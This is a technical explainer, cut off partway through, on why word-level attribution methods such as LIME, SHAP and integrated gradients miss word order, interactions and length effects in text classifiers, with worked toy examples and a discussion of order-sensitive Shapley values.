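# What word-level explanations of text classifiers miss: word order, length and position

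## What does a feature-attribution method say about a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and looking at the parameters does not reveal why the model labelled a particular review negative. Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction by giving each word of the text a score for its contribution to the output. Software usually displays these scores as coloured highlights. The format is easy to grasp, but it gives only one score per word, and the classifier's output may also depend on word order, text length or a word's position.

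Developers use the scores mainly to find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong thing. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Although it was 94% accurate on texts outside its training set, the word scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

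### Tokens, embeddings and position

Before a classifier processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The verdicts "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" contain the same four tokens (three words and a comma) but express opposite judgements. A bag of words, which records a text's words but not their order, is identical for both, and so is the average of their tokens' embeddings.

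The transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, would also confuse the two if it had only the embeddings to work with. In a step called attention, it computes a score for every pair of tokens and uses these scores to mix information between them. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that when the pair scores depend on the embeddings alone, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs of every layer in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. A classifier that bases its answer on the average of those outputs would then give both verdicts the same probability.

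*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, remedies this by adding to each embedding $x_i$ a second vector $p_i$ that depends only on the position $i$, so that the network receives $x_i + p_i$. The network then receives a different vector for "good" as the second token than for "good" as the fourth. The position vectors can come from a fixed formula of sines and cosines or be learned in training, and the two versions performed almost identically in the paper's experiments. BERT, a language model used in many studies of text explanations, learns its position vectors. Other models encode the distance between two tokens instead of each token's absolute position, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes.

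In a causal transformer, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so shuffling the input changes the result even without position vectors. Researchers have trained such models without these vectors, according to *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025). Either way, a modern classifier has the means to tell "not good, bad" from "not bad, good".

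### Scores from removing words

Many attribution methods remove words and observe how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods fit this scheme. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the results as one number per feature.

The first half of "not good, bad" is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a classifier returns these probabilities for the label "positive" (the numbers are invented):

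| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not good | 0.1 |

The leave-one-out score of a word is the output for the full text minus the output with only that word removed. Without "not" the probability would be 0.9, and with it the probability is 0.1, so "not" scores −0.8. "Good" scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Its score is negative, even though it is a word of praise, because adding it to "not" lowers the probability. The two scores add up to −1.1, although the probability is only 0.4 lower for the full text than for the empty one, because leave-one-out counts the joint effect of the two words twice, once for each word.

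Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to sentiment classifiers, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They compared three kinds of recurrent network, and the most accurate was also the most sensitive to the loss of words such as "wonderful" and "worst". Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "revelatory" in a negative review that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

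LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes many words at once. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard implementation does:

1. It counts the distinct words in the text, $d$ of them, draws a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$, and deletes $s$ randomly chosen words. It repeats this 5,000 times by default.
2. It runs the classifier on each of the mangled texts and records the probability of the label.
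3. It weights each mangled text by its closeness to the original. The weight is $\exp\left(-(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2 / 2\nu^2\right)$, where $\nu$ is a bandwidth with a default of 0.25. A text that has lost half its words gets a weight of about 0.5, and an empty one gets almost nothing.
4. It fits a linear model to the results, with a 1 or a 0 for the presence or absence of each word. The fitted weights are the explanation.

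The linear model is a surrogate that imitates the classifier only on variants of this one text. These variants are barely language; in the tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, another implementation of LIME, a paragraph about kidney stones becomes a sample that begins "As my kidney , isn' any". The closeness weight depends only on how many distinct words are removed, not on which ones, and there is no principled way to choose the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau show a case where the word "came" has a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

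On the toy example, with all four versions weighted equally for simplicity, the best linear fit is 0.675 − 0.45 for "not" + 0.05 for "good". It gives "not good" 0.275, whereas the classifier returned 0.1, and it misses the other three versions by the same 0.175. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the classifier on such variants. More samples would not improve the fit, because no pair of separate weights can capture one word reversing the effect of another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this general limitation with the example of a picture classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behavior that the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain.

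Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a text, start with nothing and let the words in one at a time, noting how much the output changes as each arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of arrival. With $F$ for the set of words and $v(S)$ for the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the formula is

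$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. For "not good" there are two orders. If "not" arrives first, it moves the output from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1, and "good" then moves it to 0.1, a change of −0.3. If "good" arrives first, it raises the output by 0.4, and "not" then lowers it by 0.8. The averages are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". They sum to −0.4, which equals the change in output from the empty text to the full one.

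The orderings in the definition are the orders in which words join the calculation. Each word keeps its place in the sentence, so "not" comes before "good" whenever both are present, and the method never gives the classifier "good not" as input. A method can therefore average over every ordering of the words without testing the effect of word order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output (together with a starting value), absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution or leaves it unchanged. LIME's default weighting breaks at least one of these conditions. The equal-weight fit above gave the same −0.45 and +0.05 only because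 there were just two words. Lundberg and Lee derived a different weighting that makes the LIME-style regression return Shapley values, and their SHAP software uses it. An exact calculation needs every subset of the words, more than a million for a twenty-word text, so in practice the values are estimates from samples.

### Scores from gradients

Gradient methods leave the text intact and use the network's derivatives, which measure how fast the output would change if a token's embedding moved slightly. This gives one number for each dimension of the embedding, and these must be reduced to a single score. One option is the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative and so cannot separate words that support the label from words that count against it. Another, gradient times input, multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the embedding and adds up the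 products, giving a score that can be positive or negative.

Both have a weakness that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a one-variable function. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although without it the output would be 0. Their alternative, integrated gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

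$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For text, the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero, which doesn't match any text a person could write. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough for a good approximation. When the method was applied to a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, it identified "total number" as a sign of a numeric question, a sensible rule, and "charles" as a sign of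 a yes/no question, which is clearly an accident of the data.

Well-regarded attribution methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". Methods also disagree on real text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which, for the same model and sentence, the token "eastwood" has the highest score of all by gradient length, the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer could not tell from these conflicting scores whether actors' names sway the classifier.

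### Deletion, masking and repeated words

An attribution method can remove a word in several ways, and the choice matters for a model with position vectors. Deleting "not" from "not good, bad" leaves "good, bad", which is one token shorter. It also moves "good" from second place to first, so the classifier receives a different vector for that word too. Masking replaces "not" with a placeholder, which preserves length and positions but introduces a token that the classifier may never have processed in an ordinary text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) lists further options, including replacing the embedding with a zero vector, averaging over words that could have stood there, and blocking all attention to the token. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in terms of such an average, although much of the software uses a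 cruder approximation.

The eli5 tutorial shows how deleting words can produce misleading scores. If a classifier's prediction depends on a certain word being in third place, deleting the second word changes the prediction only because the third word shifts. The second word then gets a score even though it played no part in the original prediction. Masking would avoid this particular error. According to a comment in the code of ferret, a library that runs several explanation methods on transformer models, masking and removal give different results. Users of the library can choose either.

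LIME has a second setting, for repeated words. By default, it treats both occurrences of "not" in "not good, not bad" as one feature, deletes them together and returns a single weight. The alternative gives each occurrence its own weight, so the first "not" can matter even if the second doesn't. The LIME package's documentation recommends the alternative only if the classifier uses word order. Practically every transformer does, so the default is not the recommended setting for them.

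The same switch also changes how the method removes words. It deletes them when it assigns one weight per distinct word, but masks them with a nonsense string when it assigns one weight per occurrence. A tokeniser may well break that string into several pieces. Anyone who compares the two settings is therefore also comparing deletion with masking.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the explanation for "not good, bad" highlights "bad" and "not" as the words that led the classifier to label it negative. That explanation would look right even if the classifier ignored word order and had only learned that "bad" signals a negative text. Such a classifier would wrongly label "not bad, good" negative too.

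Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. The same applies to an auditor deciding whether a system meets a legal or medical standard, who may approve the system because of a misleading highlight, whereas a developer misled by one would lose only a few hours.

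Asking people whether an explanation looks good does not show whether it is faithful, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the classifier used. One way around the problem is to plant a rule in the training data, so that the correct explanation is known in advance.

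Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and they would rather measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs. They also state, without endorsing it, the assumption behind word highlights, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The phrase "not good" violates this assumption because "not" changes what "good" contributes.

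## Which patterns cannot be written as one score per word?

An explanation of a text classifier can lose information at three points. First, it may represent the text as a bag of words, which merges repeated words and discards word order. Second, it usually adds up one score per word, and this sum has no term for an effect that two words have only together. Third, removal methods test the classifier on altered texts that always keep the remaining words in order, so they don't test the effect of reordering. Most proposed repairs address only one of these losses.

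### Two classifiers with the same scores

Two invented classifiers each return either 1 or 0. Classifier A returns 1 if the word "a" comes before the word "b". Classifier B returns 1 if both words occur, in any order. To explain the text "a b", a removal method can run the classifier on four versions: the empty text, "a", "b" and "a b". Both classifiers return 0 for the first three versions and 1 for "a b".

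For both classifiers, whichever word is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each word's Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 1/2. The leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1 for both classifiers, and LIME would fit its surrogate to the same four numbers. A and B differ on "b a", where A returns 0 and B returns 1, but removing words from "a b" never produces that text.

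Deleting words from a longer text can produce more variants, but the remaining words always keep their original order. Passages in SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, average 137.7 words. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) calculate in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* that this allows about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ selections of words to keep.

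Now suppose we fit a bag-of-words surrogate to A on both "a b" and "b a". A outputs 1 and 0 respectively, so the data contain the effect of order. But the surrogate receives the same input for both texts, so it must give them the same prediction $p$. The squared error, $(1-p)^2 + p^2$, is smallest at $p = 0.5$. A decision tree or a neural network would do no better than a linear model, because the bag-of-words representation removes the difference between the texts before fitting starts.

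The sum causes a separate confusion. Let classifier C return 1 if at least one of the two words occurs, and let classifier D add half a point for each. On "a b", both again have Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2. Someone looking at the scores could not tell whether the classifier needs both words, needs either one, or adds them up. Here the altered texts do contain the answer, since C returns 1 for "a" alone, D returns 0.5 and B returns 0. Only the compression into two numbers loses it. (For transformers the sum is an awkward fit in any case, since there is a proof that common designs cannot compute such a sum across texts of different lengths.)

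All this applies to methods that use only the classifier's outputs on altered texts. Gradient methods may give different scores to two networks that agree on all four versions, but the difference need not reflect word order.

### Repeated words and richer vocabularies

Scores can reflect word order when a word is repeated. In the text "b a b", removing the last word leaves "b a" and removing the first leaves "a b", so the variants contain both orders. If each occurrence counts as a separate feature, the Shapley values for A are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, because no "a" comes before the first "b". For B they are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, because either "b" will do. LIME's default setting gives both occurrences of "b" a single weight, so the two classifiers get identical scores again, even though variants with only one "b" removed could have distinguished them.

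Some software avoids that loss. The ferret library's source code calls LIME with the bag-of-words setting off, and *Source code for lime_text*, from the explanation library DIANNA, also has it off by default. The setting makes no difference for the two-word text "a b", since neither word repeats.

By default, the surrogate in ELI5 counts pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words. This would separate "a b" from "b a" if both were among the samples. But ELI5 creates the samples by deleting tokens, so for the text "a b" the pair "a b" is present exactly when both words are, and its weight would be the same for A and B. A highlighted pair "a b" is therefore not evidence that the sequence mattered, though a reader may well take it that way.

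ELI5's documentation warns that the default may be too weak for a classifier that uses a word at the beginning of a document but ignores it at the end. The position-dependent option gives each token a separate weight for each position. This option is noisier and needs more samples, and according to the documentation, the word pairs can give similar results in practice. It still fits its weights to texts with words removed, so it does not separate A from B on "a b" either.

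### Averaged embeddings

An averaged embedding represents a text of $n$ tokens by the mean of their embeddings,

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

Changing the word order doesn't change the mean, and neither does repeating the whole text, since writing it $k$ times multiplies both the sum and $n$ by $k$. Suppose the embedding of "not" is (−1, 2) and that of "good" is (3, 0). Then "not good", "good not" and "not good not good" all have the mean (1, 1). A bag of words that records counts would at least distinguish the third text from the other two.

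A sentence's length can still affect the mean. Adding one more "good" to "not good" moves the mean to (5/3, 2/3) because it changes the proportions of the words. If the proportions stay the same, so does the mean, which makes a sentence indistinguishable from a hundred copies of it.

Averaging can happen at several points, and it matters where. Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, a tutorial for a library that explains PyTorch models, uses a classifier that sorts news items into four subjects with about 90% accuracy. The classifier averages the word embeddings and passes the mean through a single linear layer. It gives a report on the swimmer Michael Phelps a 0.967 probability of being about sport.

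To explain that prediction, the tutorial keeps each token with a probability of one half, repeats this 32,000 times and fits a linear surrogate with one weight per position. It deletes the absent words because a placeholder would distort the average. The code also uses averages to weight the samples, comparing the mean embedding of each altered text with that of the original. The surrogate itself does no averaging. It highlights words such as "match" and "medals", which is reasonable for a sports report.

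Reordering the words cannot change this classifier's output, so an explanation that ignores order misses nothing here. The sum of word scores is still only an approximation, because the classifier divides by the number of words. If the linear layer alone would give "good" a score of 2 and "film" a score of 0, the text "good film" scores 1, and deleting "film" raises the score to 2. "Film" therefore gets a leave-one-out score of −1, although the linear layer treats it as neutral.

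If a developer replaced the classifier with a transformer and kept the rest of the code, word order could affect the predictions, but the sample weights and the surrogate would not reflect it. The similarity measure would also miss some deletions in repetitive texts. Cutting "not good not good" to "not good" leaves the mean unchanged, so the shortened text would count as identical to the original and receive full weight.

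### Where LIME provably works

Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME gives sensible explanations for classifiers that are already easy to understand. Their classifiers take a TF-IDF vector as input and have bounded outputs. The vector has one entry for each dictionary word, which is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in other texts. The standard version scales the vector to length 1. The vector does not record word order, so none of these classifiers can behave like A.

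LIME's weights provably settle on fixed values as the number of altered texts grows, and there is a formula for those values. The proof requires an impractically large number of texts, because that number includes a factor of $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth of 0.25. In simulations, however, runs with the usual 5,000 texts came out close to the formula. The analysis does not cover the feature selection that LIME often applies before it displays its results.

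The formula is linear in the classifier. If one classifier is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs, apart from sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau use this to treat decision trees as combinations of simple rules of the type "all of these words are present". For a rule with $p$ words in a long text, and with a very large bandwidth, their results put the weight of each word in the rule at roughly

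$$6\left(\frac{1}{p+1} - \frac{1}{p+2}\right),$$

while all other words get a weight near zero. A one-word rule gives its word a weight of 1. With two words the formula gives 6 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/2 each, and with three words 0.3 each.

One of their examples is a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a formula with 1 for a present word and 0 for an absent one, this is

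$$z_{\text{food}} + z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}} - z_{\text{food}}\,z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}} .$$

Adding up the weights of the parts gives "food" about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the other two words about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. In simulations on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words the highest weights, with "food" first. A user would correctly learn from the weights which words matter and that "food" matters most, but not that "about" contributes nothing without "everything".

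For a linear classifier, LIME's weight for a word is approximately 1.36 times the classifier's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, many distinct words and no word that dominates the vector, but the formula also matched LIME's weights well at the default bandwidth. The factor exceeds 1 because the vector is scaled to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain, much as deletion changes the denominator in Captum's averaging classifier.

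These guarantees cover the classifiers that word scores naturally explain. They also imply how LIME would explain A. In a text that contains "a" once and "b" once, with "a" first, A gives the same outputs as the two-word rule on all of LIME's altered texts. LIME would therefore give "a" and "b" scores of about 1/2 each and the other words almost nothing, and the explanation would look as clean as it does for B.

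### Interaction scores

An obvious repair is to add scores for pairs. The interaction of two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for:

$$v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing).$$

| Classifier | Outputs for empty, "a", "b", "a b" | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "a" before "b" | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| B: both words, any order | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
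| C: at least one of the words | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| D: half a point for each word | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |

The new score resolves the confusion between B, C and D. It also improves the explanation of "not good" from the earlier toy example, where the interaction is 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7. "Good" by itself now has an effect of +0.4, as expected for a word of praise, and the pair has a large negative effect.

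*PolySHAP* (2026), which fits a surrogate with interaction terms, proves that dividing each interaction equally among its members gives the ordinary Shapley values. For "not good", each word gets half of the −0.7 interaction, which gives −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 for "good", the same values as before. For A and B, each 1/2 in the table is half of an interaction of 1.

In a longer text, the interaction of two words can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley-Taylor index deals with this by taking the difference in each possible context $S$ and forming a weighted sum. For a group of words $T$, the formula in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is

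$$\phi_T = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus T} w_{|S|}\,\Delta_T v(S),$$

where $N$ is the set of all words and $\Delta_T$ extends the pairwise difference above to groups of any size. For single words the index reduces to the ordinary Shapley value. For "a b" there is only one context, the empty one, and the index of the pair is 1 under both A and B.

More elaborate indices do not help with word order. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) proves that Shapley values and the standard interaction indices of every order are linear functions of the same polynomial, which the values $v(S)$ determine completely. So two classifiers with the same outputs on all the altered texts have the same scores in every such index. To separate A from B, a method has to run the classifier on reordered text, as order-sensitive Shapley values do.

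How much an explanation loses by ignoring order depends on the classifier. *OrdShap* (2025), whose method also reorders the input, found that the output of a DistilBERT model for film reviews barely changed when the sentences came in a different order. An explanation of that model therefore loses little by ignoring sentence order.

Until recently, interaction scores were hard to compute mainly because there are so many of them. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and many methods became impractical at around 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which inputs to mask, so the important interactions can be decoded from the model's outputs instead of tested one by one.

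In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between them. Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. A model that has learned the phrase "never fails" should produce a strong interaction, but so would a model that classifies any review containing both words as positive, regardless of their order.

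Interactions can still reveal a lot about errors. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model was asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull it, and wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This combination is typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to that puzzle.

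SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs for one explanation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts, its smaller subsets usually do too. Boosted decision trees capture such nested patterns easily, so the method fits trees to the model's outputs on masked texts and extracts the interactions from them.

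Butler and colleagues measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs on masked texts that the surrogate reproduces. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, an additive surrogate eventually stopped improving as they added more masks, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. About 200 terms were enough to match the fidelity of the full set of trees. These results are good evidence that the additive form itself limits explanations of real sentiment classifiers as well as toy ones.

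But $R^2$ measures fit only on masked versions of one text, with the words in their original order. On the four versions of "a b", weighted equally, the best additive surrogate for A has an $R^2$ of 2/3. Adding the interaction raises it to 1. The surrogate with the interaction also fits B perfectly, so even an $R^2$ of 1 does not show whether a classifier uses word order.

### Word groups, phrases and sentences

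Kang and colleagues list the effort of parsing interaction terms by hand among the limits of SPEX, and two hundred terms are a lot to read. Hierarchical explanations organise interactions by merging single words step by step into larger groups, each with its own score. Many earlier versions merged only neighbouring words, so they were easy to display as a tree but could not join "courage" to "is inspiring" when other words stood between them.

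*A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) drops this restriction. Its method takes any two groups of words and measures how much the score of each changes when the other is absent. It adds the absolute values of the two changes, merges the pair with the highest total, and repeats. With leave-one-out scores on "a b", the score of "a" is 1 when "b" is present and 0 when it is absent. The score of "b" depends on "a" in the same way, so the total is 2 for both A and B.

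They tested the idea on BERT classifiers that label film-review sentences or decide whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell after they removed the 10% or 20% of words that the explanation ranked highest. Averaged over both tasks, it fell by 63.6 points with the hierarchical version of leave-one-out and 52.5 with the plain one. With LIME, it fell by 68.5 points for the hierarchical version and 62.5 for the plain one. Allowing distant words to merge also did better than merging only neighbouring words.

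Ju and colleagues concede that the measure tends to favour methods that erase words, and they did not test the explanations on people. The results still support the claim that groups help to find words that matter together. Removing words cannot show whether their order within a group matters.

Highlighted phrases are easier to read than scattered groups of words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows a negative film review containing the words "very little positive". Most of the methods it compares misleadingly highlight "positive" or a word near it, but Grad-ELLM marks the whole phrase. This is a single example, and the highlight only marks three tokens. The phrase is persuasive partly because the reader supplies the grammar that connects them.

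Other methods score the interaction between whole spans of text, which keeps the words of each phrase together even when the phrases are far apart. It is hard to say whether these methods explain a classifier better than word scores do because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, different types of explanation contain different numbers of tokens, which affects the usual tests of faithfulness.

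Rychener and colleagues used whole sentences instead of single words. They argue that removing single words suits a bag-of-words classifier but gives BERT texts unlike anything in its training. They removed either one sentence or the same number of random words from 10,000 Wikipedia passages and measured how far BERT's representations of the texts shifted as a group. The shift was 4.1 for removed sentences and 8.6 for removed words.

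They then explained a classifier that decides whether a passage answers a question, and counted the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. With ten altered texts per explanation, their sentence method scored 88.6 out of 100 for picking the right sentence. LIME, with its word scores added up for each sentence, scored 37.7 with ten texts and 58.0 with a hundred. The benchmark favors their method because the correct explanation is always a sentence, but the gap is large.

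A sentence also gives the context of its words. In one film review, LIME highlights "worst", while the sentence method returns the full remark, which shows that the reviewer meant the villain and not the plot. The method keeps the words in order because it never splits the sentence, so it cannot test whether that order mattered. If "a b" is a single unit, it scores 1 under both A and B.

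## Can word scores reveal that word order mattered?

Ordinary word scores cannot reveal that word order mattered, because they are computed from altered texts that keep the remaining words in order. To distinguish classifier A, which requires "a" before "b", from classifier B, which requires both words in any order, a method has to run them on "b a" as well. Lu and Datta (2022) do this in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* while keeping the Shapley calculation. They treat each word's occurrence in the text and its place in the sequence as two separate players, each with its own score.

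### Two scores for each word

The method treats a text of $n$ words as a game with $2n$ players, one for each word and one for each word's position. The players join one at a time, and each player's score is its Shapley value. Until a word joins, the method replaces it with a random word or a placeholder. Until a position joins, the method shuffles its word among the positions that have not joined. The value of a set of players is the classifier's average output over these random replacements and shuffles.

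The shuffling comes in two variants. The absolute-position variant tests whether a word has to stand in a particular slot. If the text is "a b c d" and the places of "a" and "b" have joined but those of "c" and "d" have not, "a" stays first and "b" second, so only "a b c d" and "a b d c" are possible. The relative-order variant tests whether a word has to keep its arrangement with other words. In the same example, "a" and "b" stay next to each other in that order but can move together through the text, which allows six arrangements, including "c a b d" and "d c a b".

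Both variants separate A from B on the text "a b":

| Classifier and variant | Word "a" | Word "b" | Place of "a" | Place of "b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, absolute position | 11/24 | 11/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| A, relative order | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| B, either variant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The table's numbers for A are averages over all 24 orders in which the two words and their two places can join. In one such order, the word "a" joins first, then the word "b", then the two places. The output stays at 0 until both words have joined. The word order is then still random, so A receives "a b" half the time and "b a" the other half, and the average output is 1/2. Under absolute position, fixing the place of "a" leaves only one slot for "b", so the output rises to 1. Under relative order, "a" can still take either slot, so the output stays at 1/2 until the second place joins.

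Each row adds up to 1, which is the change in output from the empty text to the full one. If a classifier ignores word order, every place scores zero. If the method never shuffles, every place scores zero for any classifier, and the word scores are the ordinary Shapley values. Lu and Datta point out that the shuffling does not depend on the rest of the calculation, so a developer could also add it to LIME.

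A's output on the two words depends entirely on their order, yet the place scores make up only 1/12 of the total in one variant and 1/4 in the other. They are this small because a place has no effect until both words have been added, and shuffling two words restores the right order half the time. Comparing the place scores of different classifiers on the same text is safer than treating one score as a measure of how much order matters.

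### Three networks with identical word scores

A trained network is harder to check, since nobody knows for certain what it has learned. Lu and Datta therefore trained networks on artificial tasks with known rules. (Bastings and colleagues did something similar in real sentences, with a planted pair of tokens whose order decides the label.) The inputs were sequences of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200, and there were three tasks:

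- Does the sequence begin with a duplicate, such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7?
- Does it contain two identical symbols next to each other?
- Does it contain any duplicate at all?

They trained two kinds of network, a four-layer LSTM (a recurrent network, which processes symbols one after another) and a two-layer transformer. Average test accuracy was at least 98% on every task. They then explained the networks' predictions for 1,000 sequences that begin with a duplicate. The right answer to all three questions is yes for these sequences, but the reason differs for each question.

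The ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three networks. The first two symbols shared the credit equally and the other six got none. The new method also assigned credit to the first two positions in the networks for the first two tasks, but to no position in the network for the third.

Comparing the two variants also distinguishes the first task from the second. They gave similar results for the network that detects any adjacent duplicate, because the pair counts wherever it appears. For the network that detects a duplicate only at the start, the relative-order variant spread the credit over all eight positions, because moving any symbol can push the pair away from the start.

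Lu and Datta compared the scores with an answer key of 16 numbers, one for each symbol and one for each place. These are the average correlations with the key, with zeros filled in for the place scores that ordinary Shapley values lack:

| Method | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive, absolute position | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Order-sensitive, relative order | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.76 |
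| Plain gradients | – | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | – | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, shuffled-position baseline | – | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.76 is an average over very different tasks. If the ordinary scores are exactly right about the symbols and zero for every place, the correlation is 0.65 for each of the two tasks that depend on order and 1 for the task that doesn't, which gives a mean of 0.77. So ordinary Shapley values contain no information about order, and the third task raises the average. The gap between the two new variants also comes partly from the answer key. For the first task, the key credits only the first two places, which is how the absolute-position variant divides the credit.

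The gradient methods could score symbols and positions separately on the transformer, because it adds a position vector to each symbol's embedding. They couldn't do this on the LSTM, which has no position vectors. They still did badly on the transformer, even on the symbols alone, where their correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, compared with 0.99 for all the Shapley variants. Lu and Datta suspect that setting the position vectors to zero, or moving gradually between two sets of them, produces inputs that don't correspond to any sequence.

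### Swapped nouns

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT does well on it when researchers fine-tune and test it on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. HANS is a smaller collection in which the two sentences in each pair share most of their words. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", but BERT usually predicts that it does. Its accuracy is below 20% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

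Other researchers had tried to fix this in two ways: adding training pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as a collection that contains 16 El Grecos and 16 El Grecos that contain the collection, and training BERT further on examples that a bag-of-words model fails to learn. Both methods improved accuracy on HANS, and the ordinary Shapley values of the two resulting models look identical, so a developer might well conclude that both had learned to use word order.

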